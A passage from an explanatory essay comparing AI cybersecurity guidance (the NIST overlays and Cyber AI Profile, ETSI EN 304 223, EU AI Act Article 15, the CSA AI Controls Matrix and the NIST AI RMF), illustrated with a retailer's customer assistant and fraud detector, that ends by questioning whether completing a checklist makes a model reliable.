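The overlays are also behind schedule. NIST first hoped to issue a draft for public comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The January outline moved the first drafts to between April and June 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on October 20, lists nothing newer than that outline. NIST plans an overview and four overlays, with the one for agents last. It intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, so the retailer can't wait for official guidance on its assistant.

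An executive order of September 29, 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST renamed the Cyber AI Profile the Cyber SI Profile and changed the overlay project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS. The renaming did not change any controls. NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so anyone looking for the guidance now needs to search for both names.

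### What participants asked NIST to change

NIST held a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and in writing. According to NIST, participants supported the project but wanted more about agents, more examples and a format they could filter, such as a spreadsheet. They also asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed guidance would soon be out of date. These requests are hard to satisfy together. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both the Profile's stability over time and ideas for specific guidance among the main themes.

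Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which some thought could hide real differences, such as attacks through prompts and the theft of model parameters. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a meeting in April, defends the idea behind the phrase with the example that encryption protects stored model parameters just as it protects other stored data. NIST nevertheless proposed replacing the phrase with a statement that it had identified no AI-specific considerations. The new wording is more accurate, since failing to identify a difference doesn't prove that ordinary practice is enough.

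The draft also ranked each outcome by priority, and commenters found the ranking unclear. One option was to replace it with a scale showing whether AI considerations differed minimally, significantly or substantially from traditional ones. That would have given companies an official estimate of how far their existing practices still applied to AI for each outcome. NIST preferred to have no scale because priorities vary between industries and change quickly. Its reasons are sensible, but a small company would lose a quick way to see where it needs help.

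A second essay, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a meeting in May, deals with who should do the work. NIST acknowledges that managing AI assets takes different expertise from that of traditional cybersecurity professionals. It proposes naming four roles in the Profile: developers, deployers, governance and end users. The retailer is a deployer, its managers handle governance, and the company that trained the model is the developer. NIST asked participants whether these were new roles or existing ones that now required knowledge of AI.

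Commenters disagreed about an "AI bill of materials", which would extend the list of packages that companies already keep for software. Supporters wanted it for audits, and opponents thought the standards and tools were immature. NIST suggested 14 possible entries. The retailer could fill in several itself, including the system prompt, the refund policy that the software retrieves, and its test results, but it would depend on its provider to identify the sources of the training data.

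### The European standard

The European standards body ETSI instead wrote a separate document for AI. It first published a technical specification, TS 104 223, which UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* describes as 13 core principles broken down into 72 that an organisation can track. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the work builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

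The specification's successor, EN 304 223, is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to CADE, it has a stronger status than the specification because national standards organisations formally reviewed and approved it. ETSI adopted it on December 8, 2025, and national bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

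The 13 principles cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Several, such as those on infrastructure, the supply chain and regular updates, could appear in any security standard. Others reflect how AI systems differ from other software. Under these, organisations should document their data, models and prompts, monitor the system's behaviour, and dispose of both data and models properly. Another principle covers communication with "affected entities", who may not be users, such as a customer whose order the fraud detector holds.

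A company that already follows SP 800-53 would have less work with an overlay, because it could keep its existing controls and read only the additions. A retailer that has never used the catalogue would probably find 13 principles easier to start with.

ETSI treats "AI security" as a subset of cybersecurity. This classification concerns attacks and defences, and it doesn't imply that cybersecurity covers every risk from AI.

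### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Following NIST or ETSI guidance is voluntary, but the EU AI Act is law. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their lifecycle. Its cybersecurity paragraph lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article also requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and to limit the harm when a system that keeps learning is influenced by its own biased outputs.

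The Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants, which is also one of the two uses in NIST's January outline. The same model could therefore be subject to optional guidance in the United States and a legal duty in Europe. The retailer's assistant and fraud detector are probably not high-risk. The Act classifies many credit-scoring systems as high-risk but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud.

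As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied Article 15 to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. A company that screens applicants should check the amended law before relying on any of these dates. Following the ETSI standard doesn't establish compliance with the Act, which the standard cites only as background.

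Article 15 of the EU AI Act groups cybersecurity with accuracy and robustness, and other articles cover training data, transparency and human oversight. A developer with excellent security must still meet the other requirements separately.

### A cloud checklist adapted for AI

The AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in July 2025, may be the closest thing to a direct test of how much cloud security carries over to AI. It is based on the alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, a checklist that companies use to assess cloud providers. Version 4 of the cloud list has 197 controls in 17 subject areas, and the AI list has 243 in 18, with model security as the added area.

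The alliance's AI list has 243 controls, 46 more than the 197 in its cloud list. If the alliance kept every cloud control, about four in five of the AI controls (81%) come from the cloud list. The totals don't show how many of those it rewrote. One new control on model behaviour may also take more work than ten familiar ones on passwords, so the percentage is a poor guide to how the risk is distributed.

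### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST also has a much broader document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which it describes as a way to manage AI's risks to individuals, organisations and society (NIST, 2025). The 2023 version lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and security is part of one of them.

| Characteristic | A question for the retailer | Would a security team normally ask it? |
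|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does the assistant quote the right return period? | No |
| Safe | Could its advice about a faulty heater injure someone? | Rarely |
| Secure and resilient | Can a stranger read a customer's orders? | Yes |
| Accountable and transparent | Do customers know they are writing to software, and who answers for its mistakes? | In part |
| Explainable and interpretable | Can staff tell a customer why the detector held her order? | No |
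| Privacy-enhanced | Does the model's provider keep customers' emails? | Usually |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does the detector hold newcomers' orders more often? | No |

NIST treats security as one part of governing AI. Megas and colleagues explain that the AI Risk Management Framework covers responsible use broadly and points to the Cybersecurity Framework as one tool for managing cybersecurity risk. NIST also says its overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and recommends that organisations use its frameworks together.

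This is good evidence of what NIST thinks its security documents can do, but weaker evidence about the risks themselves, because the division may partly reflect which office writes which document. The headings also don't measure the size of each risk. Security is one of seven, but it may be most of the risk for a company whose database is open to the internet.

The boundary is less strict in the details. The January outline's guidance on assessing changes warns that a small configuration change could introduce bias or drift, and it asks organisations to analyse model behaviour as well as security. A security engineer who followed this guidance would have a reason to compare the fraud detector's decisions before and after an update. Someone would still have to choose newcomers and other customers as the groups to compare for error rates.

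MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its incident-response guidance. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. MeriTalk links the plan to the fact that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. Security teams already have procedures for raising an alarm, preserving evidence and notifying people, and these would also help after an unfair decision.

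The broader framework may change. Megas and colleagues noted in December 2025 that NIST was revising it under the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion. If the new edition has less about fairness, the retailer's detector will treat newcomers no better, but the company will have one less official document prompting it to check how they are treated.

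### Whether completing a checklist makes a model reliable

The main objection to all these lists is that a company can satisfy them with an unreliable model. Suppose the retailer gives its assistant a separate identity, removes unnecessary permissions, scans for vulnerabilities and logs every action. An auditor confirms each control, but the assistant gets the policy wrong in 1% of the 600 emails it answers each day, so six customers a day receive false information.

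A list of controls can mention reliability without ensuring it. Under one control in the January outline, organisations should define quality metrics and not deploy models that fail them. But each organisation chooses its own metrics. The retailer could measure how quickly the assistant replies, set a target of one minute and pass without checking whether the answers are reliable.

Defenders of lists can answer that an auditable requirement is more likely to get a budget than good intentions are. NIST expects the Profile to have this effect. It argued against ranking the outcomes partly because organisations may use the document to justify requests for resources, and a low ranking could make it harder for an organisation to fund something it considers critical. NIST also suggests that matching roles to outcomes would let a company show auditors that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity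 activity".

Even a voluntary list can put outside pressure on a company. Mondaq's legal analysis, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, argues that the Profile could become the benchmark regulators and plaintiffs use to judge whether a company's security was reasonable. A manager who ignores an engineer's advice may take that possibility more seriously.

These are predictions about how organisations will behave, and nobody has yet shown that companies using the AI lists have fewer harmful failures. If the budget argument is right and companies fund what is on the list, then a list that omits error rates by customer group may draw money away from measuring them.

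The retailer could reduce this problem by making the monthly check of 300 random replies one of its own formal requirements, and by having the head of customer service investigate if more than three are wrong. An auditor can verify whether the check happened, who did it and what followed.

With this threshold, an assistant with a true error rate of 3% will average nine wrong replies in a sample of 300 and pass by luck in only about 2% of months. If the true rate is 1%, it will average three wrong replies and fail in about 35% of months, even though nothing has changed. A higher threshold would mean fewer unnecessary investigations but would miss more months when the error rate is too high. The published lists can't supply the right threshold, so someone who knows how much harm a wrong reply does to the retailer and its customers has to choose it.
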